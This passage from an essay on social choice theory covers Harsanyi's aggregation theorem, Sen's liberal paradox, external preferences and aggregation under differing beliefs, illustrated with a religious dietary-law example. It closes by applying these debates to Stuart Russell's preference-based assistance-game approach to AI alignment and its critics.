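To see why the theorem holds, take two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. They are equally good for everyone, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. The overall value *W* of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities, *U*₁ to *U*ₙ. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility from the toss is the average of her expected utilities from the two lotteries. By the first condition, the overall value of the toss is also the average of the two overall values. The same holds for any other odds, so *W* has to mix in the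 same proportions as the utilities. As d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, explain, a function with this property must be a weighted sum plus a constant:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*.

The third condition lets us choose positive weights, since *W* must rise when one person gains and nobody loses. We can then absorb the weights into the utilities by multiplying each person's utilities by her weight, which changes only the unit of her scale.

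The conclusion rules out any concern for equality of utility as such. Suppose Sara and a colleague toss a coin, and the winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser 0. For each of them, the toss is as good as a guaranteed 0.5, so by the third condition it is as good overall as 0.5 for both. By the first condition, the overall value of the toss is the average of the values of its two possible outcomes. If it doesn't matter who wins, those outcomes are equally good, so each is exactly as good as 0.5 for both.

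Some critics reject the conditions for this reason. A second toss might give both people 1 on heads and both 0 on tails. This toss is as good for each person as the toss with one winner, but someone who values equality may prefer it because the two people end up equal either way. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to imposing the VNM axioms on the overall ranking. An observer may think it fairer to toss a coin for the last dinner than to hand it to Sara, just as the parent with one car preferred the toss.

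The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and according to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, it fails when they don't. For example, a canteen may have to decide whether to order laboratory-grown meat before a religious authority rules on it. If the canteen orders the meat and the authority permits it, Sara gains 1 and her colleague loses 1.2, because the meat runs out before he gets any. If the authority forbids it, he gains 1 and she loses 1.2, because there is nothing else for her to eat. Sara is 90% sure of permission and he is 90% sure of a ban, so each expects to gain 0.78 from the order. By the third condition, the canteen should order the meat. But the total is −0.2 whatever the authority decides, so someone who maximises the expected total should not order it, whatever probabilities they use.

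Mongin proved in 1995 that the problem is general. If two people have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of options, Harsanyi's conditions can all hold only if both people assign the same probabilities. This restriction is serious when religious convictions count, because people disagree about whether God gave the law as well as about how much it matters.

### When utility is the square root of well-being

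Harsanyi claimed to have justified utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that he had shown only that overall good is a sum of VNM utilities, and that these may not measure well-being.

Suppose well-being has its own scale, and everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Both scales always give the same ranking of lives for a person. But a rise in well-being from 0 to 36 adds 6 to a person's utility, while a rise from 36 to 100 adds only 4. She is therefore cautious, and is indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100.

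| Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the first distribution, but someone who adds up VNM utilities, as Harsanyi does, prefers the second. Prioritarians also prefer the second, because they think that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

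Expected utility theory doesn't tell us which scale is the right one for well-being. Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with a person who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Her VNM utilities then satisfy

*U*($1,000) − *U*($500) > *U*($500) − *U*($0).

The inequality only restates her choice, and she may have made that choice because she likes taking risks. It therefore doesn't show that the second $500 would do more for her than the first.

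Harsanyi was unmoved, and thought that anyone who chose social policies by adding up VNM utilities but refused to call them welfare was merely disguising their own utilitarianism. Weymark later accepted, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse had drawn attention to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He still didn't think it gave a compelling reason to treat utility as a cardinal measure.

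### Did well-being have a scale to begin with?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning what the 100 and the 36 measure. She compares well-being to the size of a cubic package. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and whether the bigger cube needs a doorway twice as wide depends on which is meant. Similarly, Greaves argues, people before decision theory could say that one life was better for someone than another, and roughly how much better, but their use of "well-being" didn't pick out one exact scale.

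If Greaves is right, Harsanyi could stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in VNM utility without confusing VNM utility with some other quantity that utilitarians had always meant. Physicists after Einstein similarly had to decide whether "mass" would mean rest mass or relativistic mass. Given Harsanyi's stipulation, his theorem would show that utilitarianism, defined this way, follows from his conditions. Greaves accepts that he has established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because the weights needn't be equal.

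The critics need a scale of well-being that doesn't come from gambles. Greaves considers a few, including two that a hedonist might use, which are to count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states or to measure whatever in the brain turns out to produce happiness. She replies that these scales may not reflect how much a change matters. For instance, there might be many more distinguishable levels near the top of the scale than near the bottom. VNM utility has at least some connection with how much a change matters, because it comes from judgements about which gambles are better for a person.

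This reply is strong against someone who has no other scale in mind, but weaker against a committed hedonist. Greaves notes that the economist Francis Edgeworth explored a version of the counting method in 1881, which makes it harder to claim that no utilitarian before von Neumann and Morgenstern had a definite scale. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's total utility would also provide one, if we can compare differences between moments of pleasure.

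### A gamble that everyone rejects

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant the critics a scale of well-being that is independent of VNM utility. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and being indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. They prove that, under some technical conditions, each person's well-being must then be one of that person's VNM utility functions, so the two scales can differ only in their zero and unit.

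The square-root case shows why. The utilitarian finds well-being levels of 100 and 0 as good as 0 and 100, so she must give the two people's VNM utilities equal weight. She also finds 50 and 50 equally good, since the total is still 100. But the VNM utilities add up to 10 in the first two distributions and to about 14.1 in the third. She therefore can't rank riskless outcomes by total well-being and also by total VNM utility, as Harsanyi's theorem would require.

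A choice between two options makes her difficulty clearer. She can give each person 36 for certain, or toss a coin and give the winner 100 and the loser nothing. She prefers the toss because the total is 100 however the coin lands, compared with 72 without it. But each person gets a utility of 6 from the certain 36 and an expected utility of only 5 from the toss, so she would be imposing a gamble that both reject.

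A critic of Harsanyi might answer that both people are too cautious for their own good. The toss gives each an average well-being of 50, which is perhaps better for them than a certain 36. If so, their VNM utilities reflect their preferences and not what is good for them. If we rebuilt the utilities from a ranking of what is good for them, and that ranking went by average well-being, utility would be linear in well-being instead of following its square root.

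Greaves objects that this approach introduces a symbol for "true" well-being as if the word already had an exact meaning. The objection is fair if Fleurbaey and Mongin wanted to explain what well-being is, but their stated aim is the narrower one of answering Sen, from whom they borrow the independent scale. They see two ways to resist their conclusion. One is to deny that Harsanyi's conditions apply to a utilitarian, which they think no utilitarian would want to do. The other is to reject the conditions, as Diamond did.

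### Sara's place in the sum

So far, nobody in the debate over scales has disputed the order of outcomes. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume that a person's well-being and preferences rank riskless outcomes in the same way. If Sara's good is pleasure, their theorem doesn't cover her. Her utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.9 and 0, while her pleasure scores are 5, 2 and 8, and no change of scale that keeps the order can turn the first set into the second.

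Suppose Sara would rather go hungry than eat a forbidden meal, and her choice affects no one else. If we apply Harsanyi's theorem to people's preferences, as he did, then it is better overall for her to go hungry. If we apply it to what is good for each person, as in Greaves's version, and Sara's good is pleasure, then it is better overall for her to eat the meal, and her conviction does not affect the ranking.

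Now suppose that faithfulness is part of Sara's good, so that her preferences do give the right order. Going from the forbidden meal to hunger raises her utility nine times as much as going from hunger to the permitted meal. Sen and Weymark could ask why a ratio derived from the risks she would run should measure how much a breach harms her. Greaves could reply that there is no other scale by which the ratio could be wrong. But Greaves's stipulation applies to a ranking of gambles by how good they are for Sara, while the interviewer asked Sara what she preferred. If Sara refuses forbidden food partly for her own sake and partly because she thinks God deserves obedience, the ratio reflects both reasons, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's result doesn't separate them either.

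The same problem arises when Sara cares about another person. Suppose she cares about a hungry colleague's pleasure exactly as much as her own, he cares only about his own, and we can measure both people's utility on one scale. Giving him her dinner would reduce her pleasure by 3 points and increase his by only 2. Total happiness would fall by 1 point, so she prefers to keep the dinner. But if we add up their preferences, the gift scores −1 for her and +2 for him, a total of +1. The sum favours the gift because it counts his pleasure twice, once in his utility and once in hers.

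Ng (1999) uses this kind of multiple counting as an argument for adding up happiness instead. Ng would include any enjoyment Sara gets from seeing her colleague eat, but not what Sen called commitment, although commitment may determine what she does.

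## Collective choice when people hold convictions about each other's lives

So far Sara has wanted only to keep her law herself. Suppose she also prefers that nobody else eat forbidden food. Philosophers call this an external preference, meaning one about how other people live or what they receive. Her VNM utility function can include it as easily as her preference about what she eats. The difficulty begins when a group makes a choice by counting everyone's preferences.

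### One forbidden meal and two people

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd each care whether the other reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise over forbidden food.

Suppose one meal is left in the canteen, and Sara's religion forbids it. Her colleague Tom grew up in the same religion but has drifted away from it. Sara would most like the meal to be thrown away. If somebody must eat it, she would rather do so herself, because she would repent the next day, whereas Tom might leave the religion for good. Tom would enjoy the meal, but he would be even more pleased to see Sara eat it and be freed from what he considers a superstition. He hates waste, so he ranks throwing the meal away last.

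| Place | Sara's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody eats it | Sara eats it |
| Second | Sara eats it | Tom eats it |
| Third | Tom eats it | Nobody eats it |

Now apply two principles. The first gives each person control over a private matter: if two outcomes differ only in whether Sara eats the meal, her preference decides which is better for the group, and the same goes for Tom. The second is the weak Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better for the group if everyone prefers it. Together they imply that

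- nobody eating is better than Sara eating, because Sara decides what she eats;
- Sara eating is better than Tom eating, because both of them prefer it;
- Tom eating is better than nobody eating, because Tom decides what he eats.

These rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome the group picks, one of the principles ranks another outcome above it. Sen's theorem shows that any rule for combining individual rankings produces such a circle for some set of rankings if it respects unanimity and gives each of at least two people control over at least one pair of outcomes.

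The argument uses only the order of Sara's and Tom's preferences, so measuring their utilities more accurately wouldn't help. Adding up their utilities removes the circle, but it always overrides one person's wish about their own dinner. "Tom eats it" can never have the highest total, because both prefer that Sara eat it. The highest total therefore goes either to throwing the meal away, which overrides Tom's wish, or to Sara eating it, which overrides hers. Harsanyi's theorem assumes the Pareto principle, so his sums have the same effect.

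Sara sees an act of disobedience where Tom sees a dinner. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently, as Sara and Tom do, and found that the conflict can still arise.

The conflict disappears if Sara's law is stricter and forbids her to break it even to stop somebody else from breaking it. She then ranks "Tom eats it" above "Sara eats it", so she and Tom no longer agree on how to rank any two outcomes, and the principles rank Tom eating first, the bin second and Sara eating last. The conflict therefore arises only if Sara would break her law to stop Tom from breaking it.

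### Restricting rights, restricting Pareto, or bargaining

One response, proposed by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1974, is to limit the rights so that a person gives one up when using it would lead to something she likes even less. If Sara insists on not eating the meal, Tom will use his own right and eat it, which is her last choice. Under Gibbard's proposal she therefore waives her right, and the best outcome is that she eats the meal. This removes the circle, but Sara, who has the strongest conviction about what she herself eats, has to act against that conviction.

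Bargaining can lead to the same outcome. If both do as they like, Sara declines the meal and Tom eats it. Both would prefer a contract under which she eats it and he doesn't, and a liberal may think that people are free to trade their rights. *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who calls the corresponding agreement in Sen's example the pair's "joint first preference". But it is only Prude's second choice, and he settles for it because Lewd would otherwise read the book.

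The contract is hard to enforce. Once Tom has given up his claim to the meal, Sara would rather throw it away, so he would have to watch her eat it. Making sure that someone eats food her religion forbids seems a poor way to protect liberty. Sara might also refuse to sign. She can think it would be less bad for her to eat the meal than for Tom to eat it, and still think she has no right to bargain over what he eats.

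Such a refusal suggests limiting the Pareto principle instead, which Sen himself preferred. Sara can still wish that Tom would keep the law without wanting this wish to count when the group decides what he may eat. If she withdraws it from the group's decision, the unanimous preference for her eating the meal no longer binds the group, and Tom eats it. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend more on people respecting one another's choices than on any rule for combining preferences. The drawback is that Sara and Tom get an outcome that both rank below another.

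Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from a related 2001 result, which *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) restates. A social ranking that depends on anything besides people's welfare can't satisfy both weak Pareto and continuity, meaning here that tiny changes in an outcome don't make its rank jump. Suppose two outcomes leave everyone equally well off, but the ranking favours the first because that outcome respects a right. If the second is then changed to give everyone a very small extra benefit, a continuous ranking still places the first higher. Everyone prefers the second, so the ranking violates weak Pareto.

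The proof shows only that rights and unanimous wishes can't both always prevail. Kaplow and Shavell treat this as a reason not to give rights or fairness any weight of their own. But someone who is surer that Sara may decide what she eats than that unanimous wishes must always prevail can use the same proof to reject the Pareto principle.

*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) looks for conditions under which the liberal and Paretian criteria agree. One condition it defines is that people are "nonpaternalistic", meaning that each person's preferences fit with her own interest and with what other people prefer. Sara and Tom don't meet this condition, since each wants the other to eat something the other wouldn't choose. That raises the question of whether such wishes should count at all.

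### The case against counting external preferences

John Stuart Mill discussed a case very close to Sara's in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagined a country with a Muslim majority that forbids everyone to eat pork. The majority is sincerely disgusted by the practice and believes God condemns it. Mill pointed out that the ban wouldn't be religious persecution, because no religion makes it a duty to eat pork. He thought the only sound objection was that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes.

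Mill also denied that a person's feeling for his own opinion is on a par with the feeling of someone offended that he holds it. He compared the two feelings to an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. The comparison is persuasive if Tom's dinner belongs to Tom as the purse belongs to its owner. A believer who thinks God's law binds everybody would deny that it does, so Mill's argument is most persuasive to readers who already accept a private sphere.

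In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued on utilitarianism's own terms that counting external preferences, which are about what others get, as well as personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, is a form of double counting. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Four people want to swim and five want to see plays. Two others would use neither, but they admire athletes and want the pool. The theatre wins 5 to 4 if only personal preferences count. If external preferences count too, the pool wins 6 to 5, and each swimmer's preference in effect counts one and a half times.

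The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody votes twice in such a case. The two admirers have one vote each, and ignoring them would count them less than everyone else. Hart is right about the number of votes. Double counting better describes the earlier case in which Sara cared about her colleague's pleasure as much as her own.

Hart's reply does not refute Dworkin's second argument. Utilitarianism is attractive partly because it treats everyone's interests equally. Suppose many townspeople despise the theatregoers and so want them to get less. If the town counts this wish in its sum, the theatregoers lose out because of other people's contempt, and the town no longer treats them as equals.

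Harsanyi instead excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, so his other preferences still count.

| Preference | Counts for Dworkin? | Counts for Harsanyi? |
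|---|---|---|
| Sara wants to keep her own law | yes | yes |
| Sara wants Tom to keep it, for his sake | no | yes |
| A neighbour wants Tom to go hungry, out of spite | no | no |
| Tom wants a stranger to recover from an illness | no | yes |
| A citizen wants an innocent prisoner released | no | yes |

Harsanyi added another filter by counting only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Sara's wish for Tom rests on her belief that God gave the law, so anyone who applies this filter to her wish must first decide whether that belief is true.

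### What else the filter removes

The last two rows of the table show the main objection to Dworkin's filter, which is that it removes generosity and a concern for justice along with religious meddling. Often this does no harm, as with the sick stranger, whose own wish to recover still counts in full. But the prisoner's wish for release may be outweighed. Say release is worth 100 to him, and each of 1,000 frightened neighbours loses 0.2 by it. Personal preferences then favour keeping him in jail by 200 to 100, however many other citizens are appalled. Dworkin would protect the prisoner with a right that overrides the sum. He can do so because he didn't expect the sum to settle questions of justice, but a utilitarian who borrows only the filter can't appeal to such a right.

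The filter also leaves out those who have no relevant preferences of their own, such as people who are not yet born, because it excludes living people's concern for them from the total.

A better defence is that moral convictions belong in the debate about what to do rather than in the sum. The citizen who wants the prisoner released is claiming that his imprisonment is unjust. If she is right, the town should release him even if nobody else agrees, because the number of people who share her view doesn't affect whether it is true. Sara's claim that nobody may eat certain food is likewise either correct or not. This seems the right way to treat both of them as people with reasons, but the town must then judge those reasons, and a town divided over religion may have wanted to count preferences to avoid doing that.

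Personal and external preferences are also hard to tell apart. If the canteen cooks everything in the same pots, what Tom orders affects whether Sara's own food is permitted. And if she wants to live in a community that keeps the law, she can describe that as a preference about her own life, much as Parfit's exiled parent wanted to be someone whose children do well. Dworkin admitted that people's personal and external preferences are often too closely tied to separate.

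### How much weight a fervent person gets

Whichever preferences the group counts, it needs a common unit to add them up, and VNM utilities don't supply one. Two conventions for setting the unit are common. Relative utilitarianism scales utilities so that the gap between best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines this method with an average of people's beliefs. Critch, in *VNM expected utility theory*, prefers to give everyone's utilities the same mean and the same variance, which measures how widely they spread around the mean.

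The choice can decide what the canteen cooks. Suppose the canteen has 20 menus, ten with meat and ten without, and one of the meat menus contains forbidden food. Sara gives 0 to that menu and 1 to each of the other 19. Two colleagues care only about meat, so they each give 1 to every menu with meat and 0 to every menu without. Today the kitchen can cook only the forbidden menu or a meatless one.

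Everyone's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so equal ranges require no change. The forbidden menu gives the two colleagues a total gain of 2 and costs Sara 1, and the canteen serves it. For equal variances, we divide each person's numbers by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If someone gives 1 to a fraction *f* of the menus and 0 to the rest, this is

√[*f*(1 − *f*)].

It comes to about 0.218 for Sara, whose *f* is 0.95, and 0.5 for each colleague. Sara's loss is now 1/0.218, or about 4.6, and each colleague gains 2.

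| Method | Sara's loss from the forbidden menu | Her colleagues' total gain | Menu served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 2 | Forbidden |
| Equal variances | 4.6 | 4 | Meatless |

Everyone's preferences are the same in both rows. Equal variances help Sara because she objects to only one of the 20 menus and is content with the rest. This is arguably fair, since she gives way on the other 19, but the result depends on menus that nobody is proposing to cook today. With only four menus, one forbidden and two with meat, her loss would be about 2.3 and her colleagues would win.

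Scaling everyone's utilities to equal ranges also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone adds a proposal to expel everyone of Sara's religion from the canteen, and she thinks it ten times as bad as the forbidden menu. Rescaling her utilities to include the proposal shrinks her loss from the forbidden menu from 1 to 0.1, even if the proposal has no chance of passing. Adding outcomes is harmless when a utility function describes only Sara, as it was with the feast, but it changes how much influence she has when her utilities are combined with other people's.

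Neither method measures how fervent Sara is compared with anyone else. A man who would be slightly annoyed by the forbidden menu, and who doesn't care about anything else on the list, also gives it 0 and the other menus 1, so he gets the same weight as Sara. Her fervour does, however, reduce her influence over other matters. In her original utilities, a permitted dinner is only 0.1 better than hunger, because avoiding forbidden food takes up most of her scale. For the pleasure-seeker whose utilities were 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.5 better. If one permitted dinner is left, both methods give it to the pleasure-seeker, even if he and Sara are equally hungry.

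This result is strange if the numbers are supposed to measure welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions that one could treat people as equally well off when each gets their most preferred outcome, but that this is problematic for people who have expensive tastes and people who have learned to want little.

Critch interprets the numbers differently, writing that "sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare". For example, a group might be choosing which charity to support, which needn't affect any member's well-being. If each member's stated utilities must have the same mean and variance over many decisions, nobody can win every time by "shouting giant numbers". A member who puts more weight on one decision has less for the others. Sara's small claim on the last dinner then makes more sense, because she has used most of her influence on other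 decisions.

The essay adds that this is less fair when a group decides only once. Scaled down to ten people, its example is a choice between giving each person 1, for a total of 10, and giving 20 to one person picked at random while the other nine lose 1 each, for a total of 11. If the group took the second option thousands of times, everyone would do about equally well, but if it does so only once, nine people end up worse off so that one can gain.

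Critch's reading seems better, but an equal share of power doesn't determine what a person may use it for. Sara could use her whole share to stop Tom from eating forbidden food. Whether she may do so depends on whether the group may decide what he eats, which is what Mill and the believer disagree about.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Sara and Tom also disagree about a fact, because she thinks God gave the law and he doesn't. Such disagreements can lead people to favour the same choice even when their beliefs and preferences differ. In the earlier example of laboratory-grown meat, Sara and her colleague both wanted the canteen to order it because each was confident the religious authority would rule in their favour. Philippe Mongin named this "spurious unanimity". *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) mentions a well-known example from 2004 about a duel, which both men want to fight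 because each expects to win.

Suppose a town owns a famous relic. Believers are 80% sure it is genuine, and sceptics are 80% sure it is a medieval forgery. A laboratory offers to date it. For simplicity, we can treat each camp as one person who gains 10 if the test proves them right and loses 20 if it humiliates them by proving them wrong.

| Result of the test | Believers | Sceptics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
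| The relic is genuine | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| The relic is a forgery | −20 | 10 | −10 |

Each camp expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the town votes unanimously for the test. Yet whatever the laboratory finds, one camp gains 10 and the other loses 20, for a total of −10. The vote is unanimous because the camps' disagreement about the facts offsets their disagreement about which result would be good.

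Cases like this lead to Mongin's impossibility theorem, and Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason. If the town's ranking respects unanimity, it must be a weighted sum of the two camps' expected utilities. That sum multiplies the believers' values by 0.8 if the relic is genuine and by 0.2 if it is a forgery, and the sceptics' values by 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the believers' values count four times as much as the sceptics' if the relic is genuine and a quarter as much if it is a forgery. But a town that maximises expected utility must keep the same values whatever the facts turn out to be. It can do so only if both camps have the same probabilities or if it ignores one camp. According to Mongin and Pivato, the problem remains even if we drop most of expected utility theory and require only that the town prefer a policy that turns out better in every case.

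### Repairing the unanimity principle

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities. The town would then not be bound by its vote for the test, because the two camps disagree about how likely the relic is to be genuine. Society would add up people's utilities for outcomes and take a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, the town gives the relic a 50% chance of being genuine, and the test is worth −5 for each camp.

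Averaging goes wrong when people have different evidence. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a saint's grave is at one of three sites. Two scholars start out giving the first and third sites a 49% chance each and the second site 2%. One then finds proof that the grave isn't at the third site, the other finds proof that it isn't at the first, and each keeps the discovery secret.

| Site | First scholar | Second scholar | Average |
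|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| Second | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Third | 0% | 96% | 48% |

Both scholars want to dig at the first and third sites rather than the second, and both give this plan a 96% chance of success. Since they want the same thing and agree on the odds, under the repaired principle society should follow their plan. But their discoveries together prove that the grave is at the second site.

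*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* calls this problem complementary ignorance and notes that a geometric average avoids it. We multiply the two scholars' probabilities for each site, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The zeros eliminate the first and third sites and leave the second. For religious disagreements, though, the zeros are a serious drawback. One person certain that God gave no law would reduce the group's probability that he did to zero, however many believers there were. If the group also included someone certain of the opposite, all the results would be zero and could not be rescaled. Believers and sceptics also often judge the same evidence differently, so there may be no discoveries known to only one side to combine.

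Another approach lets each person hold a range of probabilities. Suppose Sara thinks the chance that God gave the law is between 50% and 90%, and she prefers one policy to another only if it is better across the whole range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that society can then respect unanimity and give everyone's values some weight if at least one probability lies in everyone's range. If Tom's range is 10% to 55%, society may use probabilities from 50% to 55%. If his range stops at 30%, society has to ignore either Sara's values or Tom's.

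Even this may require more agreement than it seems to. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studied people who find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Society must then ignore somebody's preferences unless everyone considers the same probability most plausible. The impossibility therefore returns even if Sara's best guess is 52% and Tom's is 51%.

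Unanimity can be spurious even when people's probability ranges are identical. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, and both think the chance of a certain event is between 20% and 80%. Ann gains 30 from the reform if the event happens and loses 70 if it doesn't, and for Bob it is the other way round. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform has an expected value of 10 for Ann if the chance is 80%, and for Bob if it is 20%. A principle that respects this shared reluctance would forbid society to rank the status quo at least as high, even though the reform lowers their total by 40 whatever happens.

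Kurata and Nakamura therefore respect such agreement only when people have no conflicting tastes about the outcomes at stake. Society must then take every combination of people's probabilities into account. The restriction rules out spurious agreement between Ann and Bob, but it gives little guidance about Sara and Tom, who want different things.

Some economists would respect people's unanimity about final outcomes but not about uncertain policies, and would let society use its own probabilities, because people have authority over their values but not over the facts. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that a final outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. "Sara eats a permitted meal" looks final, but it leaves open whether the authority that permitted the meal was right. As the descriptions become more detailed, society's preference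 between two policies can keep reversing.

A government that uses its own probabilities would sometimes also need an official estimate of the chance that God gave Sara's law. It doesn't need one for the relic or the laboratory-grown meat, because the total is negative whichever side is right. But a policy might do great good if the law is God's and some harm otherwise, as Sara might say of a ban on forbidden food. Any decision that weighs the two possibilities then depends on how likely the government thinks she is to be right.

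## Human preferences as the goal of AI systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that the only goal of AI systems should be to satisfy human preferences. A system with this goal would have to take account of Sara's dietary law, Tom's dislike of it, and their disagreement about whether God gave it.

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and it looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. This works on a simulated chessboard, but elsewhere people rarely manage to state everything they want, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did state. For example, software that chooses social media posts for users may have the objective of getting clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by making them more predictable.

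Russell replaces the fixed objective with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He describes the result as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. In the simplest version, only the person knows the payoffs that the robot is supposed to maximize. The robot starts with a probability for each set of payoffs she might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

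Suppose a robot is about to cook for a new user. It assigns a 20% probability to her being like Sara, who has a utility of 1 for a permitted meal and 0 for a forbidden one, and an 80% probability to her being like the pleasure-seeker, whose utilities are 0.5 and 1. The forbidden meal then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the permitted meal 0.6. If the robot can't learn anything more, it should cook the forbidden meal, just as a machine with a fixed, averaged objective would. But if it asks first, it can cook the meal she prefers, which has a utility of 1 for either type of user. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the question itself lowers utility by more than 0.2.

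For the same reason, Russell expects such a machine to accept being switched off. A user who reaches for the switch gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want, and because it is unsure of her preferences, it has no incentive to stop her.

Asking also lets a robot give each user her first choice without comparing utilities from two separate VNM scales. If the robot had to guess which of several possible users it was serving, it would need a common unit for their utilities, as the canteen did for actual people.

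### Why Russell says "preferences"

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's answer to the common charge that aligning AI with "human values" means imposing one culture's values on everybody. Gardels had argued that people share no single conception of the good life for a machine to adopt.

Russell replies that nobody he knows in the field wants to install a single set of values, and blames the misunderstanding on the word "values". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense, and says "preferences" to avoid suggesting the moral one. He thinks a machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

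He doesn't want designers to build in a moral code either. A moral dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and he thinks machines could resolve most dilemmas wrongly without a catastrophe. Giving a powerful machine the wrong values could cause one.

This answer works well for Sara's own dinner. A robot can keep her law because she wants it kept, without taking a view on whether the law is right, and it can cook Tom the meal she would refuse.

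Russell thinks the approach also works for groups. A simple utilitarian AI that adds up everyone's utilities would follow Chinese preferences when its actions affect only Chinese people, and American preferences when they affect only Americans. If the two conflict, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or God.

Trade-offs between people are unavoidable, but adding up utilities is one contested moral doctrine about how to make them. It requires a common unit and a policy on external preferences. For example, whether Tom's dinner "affects only" Tom depends on whether Sara's wish about it counts. Russell's essay lists comparing utilities between people and handling the preferences of evil people among the unsolved problems. A believer may also object to the starting point, because under Russell's principles a divine command matters only as far as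 people want to obey it.

### Where the right to life comes from

Russell concludes that there is an upper bound on the weight a religious belief can have. If someone's deeply held belief requires killing you "for no other good reason", he argues, we would say your right to life wins every time.

Adding up preferences doesn't always protect a person from being killed for other people's religious convictions. Suppose the victim's preference not to be killed has a weight of 100, and each member of a sect has a preference of weight 1 for the killing because they think God requires it. The sum favors the killing if the sect has more than 100 members. Capping the weight of each believer's conviction at 0.1 only raises that threshold to 1,000. To protect the victim from a sect of any size, the cap would have to apply to the believers' combined weight.

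If a sect believes its religion requires killing a man, other people's preferences may protect him. Most people want to live where nobody may kill them for the sake of a religion, and their preferences would usually outweigh the sect's. But his safety would then depend on having enough people on his side, and he might not be safe in a country where the sect is the majority. Harsanyi's filter for malicious preferences might not save him, since a believer can kill out of duty and with regret. Dworkin's filter would exclude the believers' preference about the victim, but it rests on a moral principle about treating people as equals.

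The limit is therefore a moral rule added to the preferences, and whoever applies it must judge what counts as a "good reason", since the believer thinks God's command is the best reason. Few people would want a powerful machine without such a rule. But once designers accept one right that no total of preferences can outweigh, they have to decide whether there are others, such as Tom's right to choose his own dinner.

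### What a ranking of options leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four theses behind much of the research on aligning AI with people:

1. People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
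3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves several people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Against the first thesis, they point out that people make mistakes in systematic ways. Researchers often assume instead that mistakes are random, and that the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

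exp(*β* × expected utility of *c*),

where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. Let *β* be 3, and give Sara her earlier utilities of 0.9 for no meal and 0 for the forbidden one. She should then choose hunger about 15 times as often as the forbidden meal, and a robot can treat a rare lapse as noise. But suppose she gives in on half of the evenings when she works late. A robot that learned only from those evenings would conclude that she finds hunger and the forbidden meal equally good.

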